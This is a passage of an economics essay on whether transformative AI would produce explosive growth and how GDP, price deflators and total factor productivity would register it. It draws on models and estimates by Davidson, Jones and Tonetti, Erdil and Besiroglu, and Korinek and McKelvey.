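Davidson thinks a similar feedback between ideas and output operated for most of history. New ideas, such as better farming methods, let societies feed more people, and more people came up with more ideas. Ten thousand years ago, world output took about 3,000 years to double. By 1900 it took 20 to 30 years. From about 1880, however, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. More output no longer meant more people, and growth in the leading economies settled at about 2% per person a year. The feedback would resume if output could buy artificial researchers.

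Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modeled world output since 10,000 BCE as a partly random process in which the size of the economy affects how fast it tends to grow. Projected forward, the model implies that output will almost certainly become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that it gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043. These dates come from the shape of the historical curve, and the model does not include AI. Davidson notes in his full report for Open Philanthropy that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades.

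Extrapolations of this kind have a poor record. In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and predicted, evidently in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman doesn't take the infinity in his model literally either. When he adds natural resources to the model, the infinities disappear and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability and that a wide range of futures is credible.

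The early data are also too poor to establish that growth accelerated steadily. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. Many economists instead explain the Industrial Revolution as a one-off shift to production methods that needed less land, which would give little reason to expect another jump. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* considers this kind of explanation plausible and finds less reason to expect a future growth explosion than the long-run figures might suggest.

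Davidson's best independent evidence for the feedback comes from Michael Kremer (1993), who compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The theory implies this match, but five regions is a small sample.

### The slowest task sets the limit

The main reason to expect slower growth is bottlenecks, like the slow tasks that hold back output in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. An economy that only builds houses might spend half its money on design and half on construction. The gain from improving design would then depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 1/2, a 10% fall in the price of design relative to construction leads builders to use only about 5% more design relative to construction.

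With equal weights and an elasticity of 1/2, output is

*Y* = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the amount of design and *b* the amount of construction. Both start at 1, so output is 1. Now let AI improve design while construction stays as it was:

| Design | Construction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |

Even if designers became infinitely productive, output would only double. Most of that increase would come from the first tenfold rise in design productivity, and further rises would add very little.

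Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the general formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If tasks that account for a share *s* of spending become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 1/2. They also use half of all paid labour, or about a third of GDP, to represent everything a person could do from a computer. Automating that work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by 50% at an elasticity of 1/2, but by only 18% at their preferred value of 0.3.

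Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had earlier used this kind of model to show that growth could stay limited even with nearly complete automation. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so activities that improve slowly make up a growing share of the economy. Something similar has happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3% now, even though computing power has grown enormously. Aghion and colleagues also found that growth could explode if AI took over every task in both production and research, but bottlenecks within research make that condition harder to meet.

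### What the remaining tasks are worth

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of model and reach a very different conclusion, partly because they let people change jobs. In the housing example, once AI does all the design, the designers can move to construction. If they are as good at it as the builders, construction doubles and output rises to 4 instead of 2. Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, which is reasonable for the first year or two but probably too pessimistic for a decade.

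Jones and Tonetti also disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu about the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti rely on a literature survey with an average estimate of 0.3, while Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. These figures describe substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that they overstate how easily one *task* can replace another, because firms can also switch a task from workers to machines. Erdil and Besiroglu consider about 0.7 realistic for consumers choosing between goods.

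This difference greatly changes the result. Suppose people must always do 5% of tasks, and machines do the rest with infinite productivity. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no movement of workers, output rises less than fourfold. With an elasticity of about 0.7 and workers who move freely, it rises roughly 36,000-fold. Neither number deserves much trust, because the estimates come from economies nothing like this hypothetical one. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that "infinite" productivity inflates the result. If AI multiplied the effort going into each task by ten, output could rise at most tenfold, even with complete automation.

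Whether growth passes a threshold depends on how fast output rises as well as how much. If output doubles over ten years, growth averages 7% a year, which passes none of the thresholds. A fourfold rise over ten years means 15% a year, still short of 20%. The same fourfold rise in five years means 32% a year, which is explosive by Davidson's definition, even if growth then falls back to 3%.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the timing by letting automation produce ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulations rest on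 a fragile estimate of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti call their "heroic measurement" and obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The bottleneck model also allows explosive growth, but later. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it assumes earlier automation than they do. Erdil and Besiroglu add that, when tasks depend on one another, the last ones to be automated are worth the most. If machines took over 1% of tasks every year, growth would be slow for decades and extremely fast at the end. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the path looks the same for 75 years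 whether or not machines eventually do everything. A long period of ordinary growth would therefore be weak evidence against a later explosion.

Other limits could still prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including that the growth wouldn't show up in statistics, and find none decisive. Land and energy would allow output to grow about a hundredfold without any gains in efficiency, since only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up and people use roughly a thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Regulation might delay AI, but they doubt it would hold for decades against such large rewards. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got around both bans. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century, given AI that can do most or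 all work, at about even. Davidson's figure in 2021 was somewhat over a third, if human-level AI arrived early enough. He also gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the economy would be doubling only every fifty years or so, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

A transition could also be too gradual to meet these thresholds. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, world output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, or about 12% a year. The economy would end up far larger than any in history, but its growth would fail Cotra's and Davidson's tests, and output would never double within four years.

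Bottlenecks may also slow growth without limiting the danger from AI. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a chain of weak links delays the benefits of AI, because nearly every link has to improve before growth accelerates, but that breaking a single link can do great harm. Someone using AI to attack the financial system, for example, would need it to be superhuman at only one task.

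## How can AI output soar without showing up in GDP?

A threshold such as Davidson's 30% a year is useful only if fast growth reaches the official statistics. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the real output of the American AI sector grew more than twentyfold in 2025. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, reports in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that the economy grew at an annual rate of only 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. Both sets of figures could be right, because real GDP depends on prices as well as quantities and leaves out most of what businesses sell to other businesses.

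### From spending to real output

Statisticians can't add loaves to haircuts, so they divide what people spend on each kind of product by a price index, called the deflator. For packaged software, for example, BEA divides firms' receipts by an index that it builds from official producer prices and adjusts for changes in quality.

The quality adjustment matters most for products that change quickly. A price index has to compare products of the same quality, but by 2018 hardly anyone wanted a 2005 computer. Statisticians therefore use hedonic adjustment, which treats a computer as a bundle of characteristics, such as speed and memory, and estimates what the old bundle would cost today. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the American consumer price index for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, mostly because shoppers were buying better machines rather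 than paying less. When the deflator falls by three-quarters, unchanged spending on computers counts as a fourfold rise in output.

To combine products into one growth rate, statisticians weight each quantity by its price, and the result depends on which year's prices they use. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of an economy that makes only apples and brass. At first, people buy three units of each at $1 a unit. Then a better way to make brass cuts its price to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, or by 36%.

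Until 1996 BEA used the prices of one fixed year. It now uses a chained index, which compares each period only with the one before and multiplies the results together. For each step it takes the geometric mean of growth at the old prices and growth at the new ones, called the Fisher index. For apples and brass this gives √(3 × 1.36) = 2.02, so output roughly doubles.

Now suppose that every year the price of brass falls by another 90%, people buy five times as much of it as the year before, and the apple industry stays the same.

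| Year | Brass produced | Price per unit | Brass's share of spending | Measured growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 15 | $0.10 | 33% | 102% |
| 2 | 75 | $0.01 | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 375 | $0.001 | 11% | 41% |
| 5 | 9,375 | $0.00001 | 3% | 13% |
| 7 | 234,375 | $0.0000001 | 0.8% | 3% |

Brass output grows by 400% every year, yet by the seventh year the whole economy is growing at an ordinary 3%. Over the first five years, total output rises 6.6-fold by the chained index, more than 1,500-fold at year 0 prices, and by 3% at year 5 prices.

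Measured growth fades because buyers run out of valuable uses for brass and spend a shrinking share of their money on it. The falling share of computers in American business income is a milder case of this. A collapsing price alone wouldn't hide the boom. If people had bought ten times as much brass whenever the price fell by 90%, brass would have kept half of all spending, and measured growth would have stayed above 200% a year.

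### Old prices or new ones?

In his essay, Wentworth asks why American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. He guesses that a smartphone or an internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times the average person's yearly income in 1960, if anyone could have supplied it at all. Measured at 1960 prices, output should therefore have grown by a factor of hundreds.

He says this happens because real GDP gives most weight to whatever is expensive today. He supposes that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion, so at recent prices all the transistors of 1960 would be worth practically nothing. Housing has a large weight, and builders still work much as they did in the second half of the twentieth century. Real GDP therefore mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least.

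Wentworth thinks the smooth growth of GDP through earlier technological upheavals is almost no evidence that AI will progress gradually, though some people rely on it. Even after a huge jump in AI, some things would remain hard to produce (he suggests paintings by the old masters), and these would dominate GDP.

This argument works best for an index that uses the prices of one recent year. A chained index counts a boom while it is happening, as the 102% in the first year of the brass example shows. Wentworth accepts that rapid growth in one sector can raise measured growth for a few years before the sector's weight shrinks, so a sudden jump in something people spend heavily on could still push GDP past a threshold. His conclusion holds up better over several decades. He also thinks slow GDP growth reflects something real, because progress in recent decades has been concentrated in information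 technology, whereas a century ago nearly every major industry was improving quickly.

Wentworth later added that old prices are the right ones for judging how strange the future will look. GDP at 1960 prices shows how strange the present would seem to someone from 1960, so GDP at today's prices should show how strange the future would seem to us. The economist Philip Trammell disagrees. Suppose that next year someone finds a way to make caviar very cheaply, and someone else starts selling a car that runs on it. GDP at this year's prices would soar because every tank of caviar would be valued at its old, high price, but the world would look much the same.

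Trammell also gives an example in which complete automation leaves measured growth lower than before. People start with a single good, whose output grows by 2% a year. Automation then raises productivity growth to 30% a year and makes a second good possible. People already have enough of the old good to prefer the new one, so all the extra capacity goes into the new good for fourteen years, until they consume 66 units of it for every unit of the old. After that, output of the old good doubles every year, while productivity in the new good stops improving. The old good is now only 1/67 of spending, so its 100% growth adds only 1.5% a year to GDP. Without the second good, GDP would be growing by 100% a year, but people would be worse off.

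Growth slows in this economy because people want new things, and the new things happen to improve slowly. The cause isn't a bottleneck that only humans can clear, since machines can do every task. Trammell doesn't consider this a strong reason to expect low growth after full automation. He thinks GDP has roughly tracked living standards and productive capacity in the past, but that nothing about how it is constructed guarantees this will continue.

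### Output without a price

Much of what people get from AI is free, so it lacks the price that both sides of that argument assume. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from May 2025, when OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. More than nine in ten of those users paid nothing, and national accounts record no household consumption for them. Statisticians could value free use at what it costs to provide, at the price of the paid version, or from experiments in which people choose between the service and a sum of money. These methods could easily give very different estimates.

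GDP also misses the gain from having a new product at all, because a price index can follow the product only after it goes on sale. Korinek and McKelvey cite Jerry Hausman's 1999 finding that the American price index for telecommunications overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it left out mobile phones. A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined a pill that gives people thirty more years of good health. The pill would add a lot to GDP if it started out very expensive and gradually became affordable. If it were very cheap from the first day, it would add almost nothing, and GDP might even fall as people stopped paying for other medical care.

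Statisticians try to adjust for changes in quality, but mostly for goods such as cars, whose features are easy to list and fairly stable. They often measure health care by its costs or revenue, so a system that helps doctors make fewer mistakes may not raise recorded output. The same is true of public services valued by their inputs. Brookings' *Counting AI* describes another case, in which software companies add AI features to existing products without raising the price. In principle the deflator should treat this as a price cut, but software deflators are often too coarse or too slow to do so. Sometimes even the unit of output is unclear. Coyle and Poquiz ask whether an AI-generated song should be measured by its length or its complexity, and whether it should count for as much as one by Taylor Swift.

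Measured output can even fall while people become better off. If a chatbot sorts patients accurately, they pay for fewer consultations, and if software speeds up legal work, clients pay for fewer hours. Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this "output-saving technical change". Coyle and Poquiz think the effect may be temporary, since people will eventually spend the savings on something else.

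GDP excludes unpaid housework. Some statistical offices estimate its value separately, usually by multiplying the hours people spend on it by what a paid worker would earn. If robots did the laundry, an estimate made this way would fall even if just as much laundry got done, because people would spend fewer hours on it.

Some of these gaps are deliberate. GDP measures production for the market, so it excludes housework and the pleasure people get from a free chatbot. But failing to count an improvement in a product that people pay for is an error by GDP's own rules. Some omissions also make AI look more beneficial than it is, since the accounts don't subtract the cost of greater exposure to cyberattacks or the income that writers and artists lose when AI companies train on their work.

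### How fast AI output is growing

Korinek and McKelvey try to correct the quality error for AI itself. They start from projections of the electricity that American AI data centres use. For a given mix of chips, computing work rises in line with power, so they can calculate how many hours each type of chip runs from the electricity figures and the chips' specifications. They then multiply these hours by each type's rental price to get total spending. Data on global chip sales, which are largely independent, show a broadly similar pattern.

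| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Growth in spending | – | 145% | 142% |
| Computing capacity, in Nvidia H100 chips | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth in capacity | – | 212% | 214% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted AI output | – | 2,290% | 2,271% |

The $219 billion is an estimate of what the computing would cost to rent. Companies that own their chips never pay that bill.

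The last row depends on two further adjustments. One is for inference, which means running finished models for users. Korinek and McKelvey group models by benchmark score and track the lowest price in each group on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They combine the groups in a chained Fisher index, the kind BEA uses for GDP. The price of a million tokens (fragments of words) at a fixed level of performance falls by about 97% a year, so a dollar buys roughly 35 times as many tokens. But models also use about 2.2 times as many tokens each year to answer benchmark questions, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much inference output (35 ÷ 2.2), equivalent to a deflator falling by 94% a year. Spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold, so real inference output grew about 39-fold in a year (roughly 2.4 × 16).

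The other adjustment is for training new models. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Since computing capacity also tripled, real training output grew nearly ninefold. Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies divide their computing equally between training and inference, so they average the 39-fold growth in inference and the ninefold growth in training. Total output therefore grew about 24-fold, an increase of nearly 2,300%.

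They then calculate an "AI GDP" by imagining that all the data centres and AI laboratories stood on an island that imports its electricity and labour. In 2025 the island's output, minus those imports, was worth about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of America's passenger airlines. At 2023 prices it was worth $31 trillion, roughly as much as the entire American economy. This is Trammell's caviar problem on a national scale, because nobody would have bought anything like that much AI at 2023 prices.

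### Six missing percentage points

AI computing was about 0.3% of American GDP in 2024. If its output grew by 2,000% in 2025, a simple calculation (0.3% × 20) suggests it should have added about six percentage points to GDP growth that year.

Six points is too high even on Korinek and McKelvey's own figures, because the calculation uses only 2024 prices. At 2025 prices, AI computing was about 0.7% of GDP, and since nearly all of that output was new, it added about 0.7 points. A Fisher index would give a figure between the two, from three to four points. Korinek and McKelvey put the upper bound at two points for 2024 and four for 2025. They reach it only by assuming that every improvement in AI passes straight into the final goods and services people buy.

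That assumption matters because firms use most AI services as intermediate inputs, which they buy to make something else. GDP doesn't count such inputs separately, just as it doesn't separately count the flour a baker buys. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), written for BEA, gives an example. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 comes from the AI provider and $75 from the software company.

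Suppose that a year later $25 buys twenty times as much code generation, but the software company sells the same program for the same $100. At the old prices, the AI provider now produces $500 of output. The software company uses up that $500 of output to make a program worth $100, so its contribution is minus $400. The two companies' contributions still add up to $100. Although minus $400 looks absurd, the total is right because the customer got the same program as before.

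GDP would rise if the software company used the better tool to write more or better programs, provided that the software deflator captured the improvement. The accounts can therefore record AI's benefits in the products it helps to make, but nobody can separate them there from other gains. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds early signs of this in industries that use AI more intensively, which tend to charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This is a correlation, and AI may not be the cause.

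Some AI production enters GDP directly. Household subscriptions count as consumption, and research and in-house software count as investment. But statisticians often value in-house work at what it costs, in which case a laboratory that gets three times as much from the same training budget adds no more to GDP. Investment in new data centres also adds to GDP, minus any imported equipment, and is the part of the AI boom that is easiest to find in the statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) documents a sharp rise in spending on buildings and chips, and higher prices for inputs such as memory.

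Spending on AI computing more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025, so its share of the economy is growing, unlike that of brass in Wentworth's example. AI has had little visible effect on GDP because this share is still small, firms buy most of its output as an input to their own production, and official deflators miss much of the improvement in AI. A shrinking share could become important later if people run out of valuable uses for more AI.

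### How far to trust the deflator

The 2,000% figure depends almost entirely on the 94% annual fall in price. Korinek and McKelvey note that official statisticians treat falls of 20–30% a year as exceptional, even for semiconductors. If the price of useful AI had fallen by 30% a year, AI output would have grown by about 250% in 2025, and the simple calculation would give less than one percentage point of GDP growth instead of six.

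Whether 94% is too high depends on how much users value higher benchmark scores. *Conversable Economist* suggests that speed and power may matter a great deal up to some point and very little beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey agree that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. The index may also overstate the savings of customers who stay with one provider, since it always follows the cheapest model in each group.

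Coyle and Poquiz give reasons to doubt that any index of this kind can capture what AI does. The characteristics of AI services change quickly and are hard to observe, and the benefits often consist of fewer errors or less time spent, which a count of tokens doesn't measure. They would rather collect data on outcomes and on how people use their time. Such data would be more informative about welfare, but it would take a long time to gather and be hard to turn into a single growth rate.

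Assuming an equal split between training and inference is less of a worry. Output would still have grown by nearly 800% a year if companies had used all their computing for training, and by about 3,800% if they had used it all for inference. It is safe to conclude that the AI sector is growing extremely fast, but how much this should add to GDP is far less certain.

### A separate account for AI

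Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no separate line for AI. The tables behind GDP are detailed enough to list three kinds of blade for powered circular saws, but they group AI chips with other chips and AI software with other software.

A satellite account would fill part of this gap. It is a set of statistics that follows the same rules as GDP but covers one theme across many industries. BEA already has one for the digital economy, which came to 10.0% of GDP in 2022. To build one for AI, BEA would have to decide which products count, estimate how much of each product category is AI, and trace the industries and workers that produce it. It lacks good data for the second step. In a later policy brief, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak say BEA would probably have to buy price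 data from private firms, and that new government surveys would take many years.

Progress may be faster than that. In June 2026 BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. Britain's statistical office is preparing its own account, described in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. Brookings proposes a quicker alternative, an index of how many tokens each industry and region uses, which AI companies could compile from their existing records.

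These projects would make AI's growth much easier to attribute than it is in GDP. They would show how big the AI sector is, and perhaps how intensively others use its products. A large AI sector could still leave the rest of the economy much as it was, so a satellite account can't settle whether AI has been transformative.

### Has mismeasurement hidden a boom before?

Productivity growth slowed in most rich countries in the mid-2000s, just as smartphones and free online services were spreading. Many people suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits. Korinek and McKelvey report that David Byrne and colleagues (2016) and Chad Syverson (2017) both found that the measurement errors were real, but were too small to explain the slowdown and did not match its pattern across countries.

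Korinek and McKelvey accept this finding and don't claim that errors in measuring AI have much effect on GDP today. Other evidence gives little sign of a hidden boom. In an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Syverson calculates that American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. The pickup began while investment in AI was still small. Productivity growth has improved more in the sectors that use AI most, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance, largely because productivity growth also sped up in retail, which uses little AI. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent gains mostly reflect causes older than generative AI. However, Syverson cautions that official figures can understate productivity when a technology is new and firms are making investments that the accounts don't record.

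Korinek and McKelvey are mainly concerned that AI's effect on GDP could change in the future. Better chips and free online services helped people do things, so human time and attention limited the gains. AI may eventually replace the people. Customers would then compare the price of AI with a worker's wage instead of with the price of last year's model, and the price might stop falling so quickly. After years of barely affecting GDP, growth in AI capacity could then affect it much more directly, and the official figures might change abruptly, with little warning.

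## Is total factor productivity a better test than output?

Output can surge because firms build many data centres or people work longer hours, even if nobody has found a better way to make anything. Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes that kind of growth, so it seems closer to what people mean by a technological revolution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use it in their 2025 definition of transformative AI. But AI might transform the economy mainly by adding to its stock of equipment, in which case TFP would exclude most of the change.

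### Growth accounting

Economists often describe an economy with the equation

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α),

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, α is capital's share of income and *A* is TFP. In terms of growth rates, this becomes

output growth = α × capital growth + (1 − α) × labour growth + TFP growth.

Nobody can observe *A* directly. Statisticians estimate the other terms, and TFP growth is whatever output growth they can't account for.

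Economists weight each input by its share of income because competing firms should pay for each input about what it adds to output. If capital earns 40% of income, 1% more capital should raise output by about 0.4%. The shares are a poorer guide where firms have a lot of market power. The figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) imply a capital share of a little under 0.4 for American business in 2025.

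TFP reflects more than technology. The other influences the Bureau lists include efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources. TFP also rises when demand is strong and firms use their machines harder. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* therefore includes a second series that removes changes in utilisation.

TFP also leaves out some technology. The Bureau counts software and research as capital, and between 2019 and 2024 research and development added more to capital growth than any other type of intellectual property. When a company earns money from an AI model it developed, growth accounting treats much of that income as a return on investment. Benefits that spill over to other firms still count toward TFP.

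### Three to five times which average?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI could raise TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average by making new goods and production methods possible, making cognitive labour much more abundant, or leading to new kinds of economic organisation.

Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the definition mentions no base period, and the choice matters a lot. The Bureau's figures for American private business outside farming give these thresholds:

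| Base period | Output per hour, growth per year | TFP growth per year | Three to five times TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2025 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.7–4.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% | 2.7–4.5% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% | 3.9–6.5% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 1.8–3.0% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 3.0–5.0% |

TFP growth of 3% a year would be five times the average for 2007–2019, but less than three times the average for 2000–2007. It is also unclear whether "at least three to five" means three is enough.

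The rule also needs a minimum duration. The San Francisco Fed estimates that American TFP grew at an annual rate of 3.5% in the third quarter of 2025, nearly four times its long-run average, but was shrinking slightly by the second quarter of 2026. Under a rule that could be met in a single quarter, the transition would have started in the summer of 2025.

Output grows faster than TFP in the long run, because a more productive economy can also afford more capital. If people keep investing the same share of their income, capital eventually grows as fast as output. Putting this into the growth-accounting equation gives

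growth of output per worker = TFP growth ÷ labour's share.

Suppose TFP normally grows by 1% a year and labour's share is two-thirds. Output per worker then grows by 1.5% a year and doubles in about 47 years. If TFP growth rises to between 3% and 5%, output per worker grows by 4.5% to 7.5% a year and doubles in roughly 10 to 16 years.

AI could meet the TFP definition with output growth far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. With a constant workforce, output could grow by 30% a year in the long run only if TFP grew by 20% a year, twenty times its normal rate. AI could therefore easily meet the TFP definition and fail the output tests that Cotra, Davidson and Christiano proposed.

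The rule is still demanding by the standards of past technologies. Syverson reports that American output per hour grew by nearly 3.0% a year during the productivity boom of 1995–2004, and that earlier booms of this kind raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Computers and the internet would not have qualified. Highly capable AI might not qualify either, if economists are right about its effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists expected GDP to be growing by only 3.5% a year by 2050 even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which is probably too slow to meet the rule.

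### Growth without any TFP growth

Suppose the capital stock doubles in one year while the workforce and the technology stay the same. If capital's share is 0.4, output is multiplied by 2^0.4, or 1.32. It has grown by 32%, enough for Davidson's threshold, and TFP hasn't grown at all. (The equation in growth rates would give 40%, but it is accurate only for small changes.)

The larger capital's share, the more growth TFP leaves out:

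| Capital's share | Output growth when capital doubles | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

TFP leaves out growth that comes from adding capital, which is sensible in an ordinary economy because such growth can't last. If capital's share of income is 0.4, ten doublings of capital would raise output only 16-fold, because the same number of workers would have to run 1,024 times as much equipment. Only better methods can keep incomes rising for centuries. This is probably the best argument for TFP as a measure of technological change.

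The argument fails if machines can do the workers' jobs, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of artificial workers. Capital's share of income then approaches 1, and doubling capital roughly doubles output even if nobody invents anything new. Growth accounting would attribute all of that growth to capital.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that, across the models they review, fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it. If that is right, a TFP test could miss the main way AI would change growth.

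TFP would rise when firms first switched to the machines, but possibly very little. If a machine costs $49,000 a year and does the work of an employee who costs $50,000, the firm saves 2%, and that saving counts towards TFP. The more important change is that firms can now add as many of these machine workers as they can afford to build, and each extra one counts as capital rather than as TFP growth.

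This poses a problem for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition. They expect faster TFP growth partly because AI would make cognitive labour abundant. But if that abundance comes from companies filling data centres with artificial workers, much of the gain would be attributed to capital rather than TFP.

A boom with no technological progress is an extreme case. AI that could run factories could presumably improve them too, and cheaper chips raise TFP in chip-making if the official deflators capture the improvement. TFP growth would probably rise in a real transition, though perhaps by much less than output growth. To catch growth that TFP misses, anyone using it as a test could also track capital's contribution, which the Bureau already publishes.

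### The productivity J-curve

TFP can also misstate when progress happens. Firms usually have to retrain people and reorganise their work before they benefit from a major new technology, and Syverson explains how this distorts the statistics. If a company pays a team to build an office, the office counts as output, but if it pays a team to redesign the company around AI, the accounts record the team's wages and not the resulting more effective organisation.

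Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $100,000 of goods a week. The company moves ten of them to work on the redesign, so measured output falls to $90,000. The hours worked are the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the redesign may be worth what it costs. When the ten employees return to their old jobs, the company produces $120,000 a week, and its measured productivity rises by a third.

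That jump in measured productivity overstates the true gain. Part of it only reverses the earlier fall, and part of the rest is a return on the redesign, a form of capital that nobody counted. Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises above its true level, roughly tracing a J.

For a whole economy, the early error depends on how fast unmeasured investment is growing. If it rises from 2% to 3% of true output in one year, measured growth is about one percentage point too low, which is enough to hide a normal year's TFP growth. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that with earlier technologies, growth could be understated for well over a decade and the accumulated error could exceed 10%. Building data centres doesn't cause this problem in the same way, because the accounts already include buildings and chips.

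The J-curve is one explanation for the Solow paradox, named after Robert Solow's 1987 remark that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Less than a decade later, productivity growth picked up strongly. Bove (2026) sees a stark similarity between the early internet and AI today, since AI has also had little measurable effect on the economy as a whole.

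Syverson's essay cites Paul David's account of the electric motor, in which factories had to reorganise before they could benefit. One reader of the essay thinks the example shows a different pattern, in which productivity might stay flat for years and then leap, with no gradual curve to extrapolate. The reader argues that the factories gained nothing until their old power systems wore out and their owners rebuilt the plants around electric motors.

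Either pattern makes slow TFP growth hard to interpret. Syverson accepts that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI was having no effect. That is fair, but it means someone who believes in AI's effects could dismiss disappointing figures for ten years or more. If the J-curve applies, TFP would also pass a threshold late and then overstate how fast technology was improving.

### Hulten's theorem and the small estimates

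Many economists who forecast AI's effect on TFP start from a theorem that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If markets work efficiently, a small productivity gain in one industry raises TFP in the whole economy by the gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For example, if an industry with sales worth 5% of GDP gets 10% more output from the same inputs, TFP rises by 0.5%. Economists don't need to trace which firms buy from which others, because prices already reflect how much each product is worth to its buyers.

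Daron Acemoglu applied the same reasoning to tasks in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The gain in TFP is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI takes over or assists with, multiplied by the average cost saving. Acemoglu assumed, roughly, that over ten years AI would save 15% of the cost of tasks that make up a little under 5% of GDP, which gives a total gain of about 0.7%, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the small figure to Acemoglu's view that most of the exposed tasks are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both.

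Other economists use similar methods and get higher numbers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel start from estimates of the tasks that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could do with additional software. Their range is wide because they vary how many firms adopt AI and how many tasks are profitable to automate. They also expect the gains to fade unless AI automates the production of ideas. In an OECD estimate, Filippucci, Gal and Schief model each sector separately and find that sectors with little AI may limit the overall gain.

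The table adds each estimate to the Bureau's long-run average of 0.9% a year:

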